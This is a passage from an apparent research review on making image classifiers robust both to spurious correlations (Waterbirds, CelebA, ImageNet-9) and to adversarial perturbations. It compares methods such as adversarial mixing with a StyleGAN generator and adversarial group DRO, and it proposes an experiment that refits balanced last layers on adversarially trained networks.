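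The test closest to Waterbirds uses ImageNet-9. Xin and colleagues trained on objects with backgrounds from their own class and tested on objects with random backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 71.9% with ERM to 72.6%. The gain is about 29 of the 4,185 test images, or roughly one standard error of either figure. The training set formed a single domain, so the method had only one perturbation for all the images, the setting that suits it least.

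The small perturbation budgets also make the proposed explanation doubtful. On NICO, the best results came with ℓ2 budgets between 0.01 and 0.1, at most a fifth of the budget that Ilyas and colleagues used on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. Perturbations this small cannot hide a background such as a lawn. Larger budgets lowered accuracy, which Xin and colleagues attribute to damage to the core features.

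### Attacks on chosen properties of an image

A larger change of background needs a different kind of attack. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, search through images that a generative model can produce. They describe an image by two sets of numbers, z_core for the properties that determine the label and z_free for the rest, and train on

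minimise over θ: average of [ max over z_free of ℓ(θ; G(z_core, z_free), y) ]

where G turns the numbers into an image. This resembles adversarial training, except that the attacker may make large, visible changes to some properties and none to others. It also resembles counterfactual data augmentation with edits that keep the label, except that the search picks the edits that the current network finds hardest.

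For G, they used StyleGAN, an image generator in which some inputs control coarse structure, such as the pose of a face, and others, which they treated as z_free, control finer details such as colour scheme. Before training, the method has to find inputs that reproduce each image, which takes 2,000 optimisation steps in their example code. For every training example, it then tries up to five random settings of z_free and adjusts each for seven steps, stopping early if the network makes a mistake.

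The search is useful when the generator itself is biased. Gowal and colleagues trained a linear classifier on digits coloured red, green or blue and compared their method with random choices of z_free:

| Images used to train the generator | Random mixing | Adversarial mixing |
|---|---|---|
| equal colours | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| 99% red | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| 99.9% red | 53.6% | 85.0% |

When nearly all the generator's training digits were red, random mixing seldom produced any other colour, while the search still found green and blue digits. The search therefore addresses part of the generator problem in counterfactual augmentation, but it does not help if the generator cannot separate the properties.

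On CelebA, the method was tested on whether a person is smiling. The second column gives accuracy when an attacker may change z_free:

| Training | Unaltered images | Attack on z_free |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 90.2% | 18.6% |
| adversarial training on pixels, ε = 4/255 | 91.1% | 60.9% |
| random mixing | 90.4% | 23.5% |
| adversarial mixing | 92.3% | 74.6% |

Pixel-based adversarial training protected against this attack much better than random mixing did. Some successful attacks on z_free may therefore depend on faint patterns in the generated image rather than the visible changes. If so, adversarial mixing could also improve accuracy under pixel attacks, but Gowal and colleagues did not measure that. They also tested on CelebA's ordinary test set without separating the groups, so the higher accuracy there doesn't show that the network stopped using a particular shortcut.

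z_free has to suit the task. The finer inputs would be a bad choice for the usual CelebA task, because a new colour scheme can turn blond hair brown while the label stays "blond". They would probably also leave most signs of gender unchanged. For Waterbirds, the generator would need inputs that change the scenery without changing the bird.

### What the methods need and what they cost

The costs below are estimates from the algorithms, counting gradient computations for each update:

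| Method | Needs besides class labels | Tested against spurious correlations | Tested against pixel attacks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adversarial group DRO | group labels | yes | yes, with a weak attack | about 6 times ERM with five attack steps |
| adversarial training for the worst class | nothing | no | yes, including AutoAttack | about 8 times ERM with seven attack steps |
| group DRO with perturbed features (Jo and colleagues) | group labels | yes | not in the main experiments | slightly more than group DRO |
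| group DRO with a price on movement (Konti and colleagues) | group labels | only as accuracy across groups in financial data | no | several search steps per example |
| domain-wise adversarial training | domain labels, if there are several domains | yes | no | about twice ERM |
| adversarial mixing | a generator that separates the properties, and knowledge of which ones don't affect the label | yes, on coloured digits | no | up to 35 search steps through the generator, after encoding every image |

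Only adversarial group DRO has an entry in both test columns, and it needs group labels and all the compute of adversarial training. Refitting only the last layer of an existing adversarially trained network on balanced groups would combine the two remedies with less compute.

### A balanced last layer on robust features

Moayeri and colleagues fitted last layers to robust features using the biased Waterbirds training set. Other work also fitted new last layers to robust features without balancing the groups. None of these studies used group-balanced data to fit a last layer to an adversarially trained network and then measured worst-group accuracy under attack.

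The experiment would need little new training:

1. Take publicly released ImageNet networks, some ordinary and some adversarially trained at several ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, and freeze everything except the last layer.
2. For each network, fit one last layer to the biased Waterbirds training images and another to a balanced draw from the validation set, which has room for 133 images per group.
3. Fit a third last layer to the same balanced images, perturbing them against the whole network as the layer learns.
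4. Measure the accuracy of every group on unaltered images and under AutoAttack, using the same checkpoint for both and repeating the balanced draws.

The same tests on CelebA would allow a comparison with adversarial group DRO if both methods were tested against the same attack with the same budget. The features could also come from networks adversarially trained directly on Waterbirds or CelebA, which would take more compute but might let the extractor learn robust features for the task.

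The worked example shows the pattern to look for with real images, a moderate loss of clean accuracy and a large gain in accuracy under attack, but its numbers are not predictions for those images.

The comparison would also help explain why Moayeri and colleagues found more reliance on backgrounds. If a last layer trained on balanced data brings worst-group accuracy on unaltered images close to that of an ordinary network, the robust features still contain good information about the birds, and the biased last layer gave it too little weight. If accuracy stays low, adversarial training has probably removed information about the birds that no new last layer can restore. Testing several perturbation budgets matters because Wang and colleagues predict that small ℓ∞ perturbations can reduce reliance on a moderately correlated spurious feature.

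Third, worst-group accuracy could be high on unaltered images but low under attack. The balanced layer would then have shifted weight to fragile features that the network still computes, as can happen when the last layer of a robust network is refitted on ordinary images. The layer fitted to perturbed images would show whether refitting only the last layer can avoid this. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, small enough to detect differences as large as those on CelebA.
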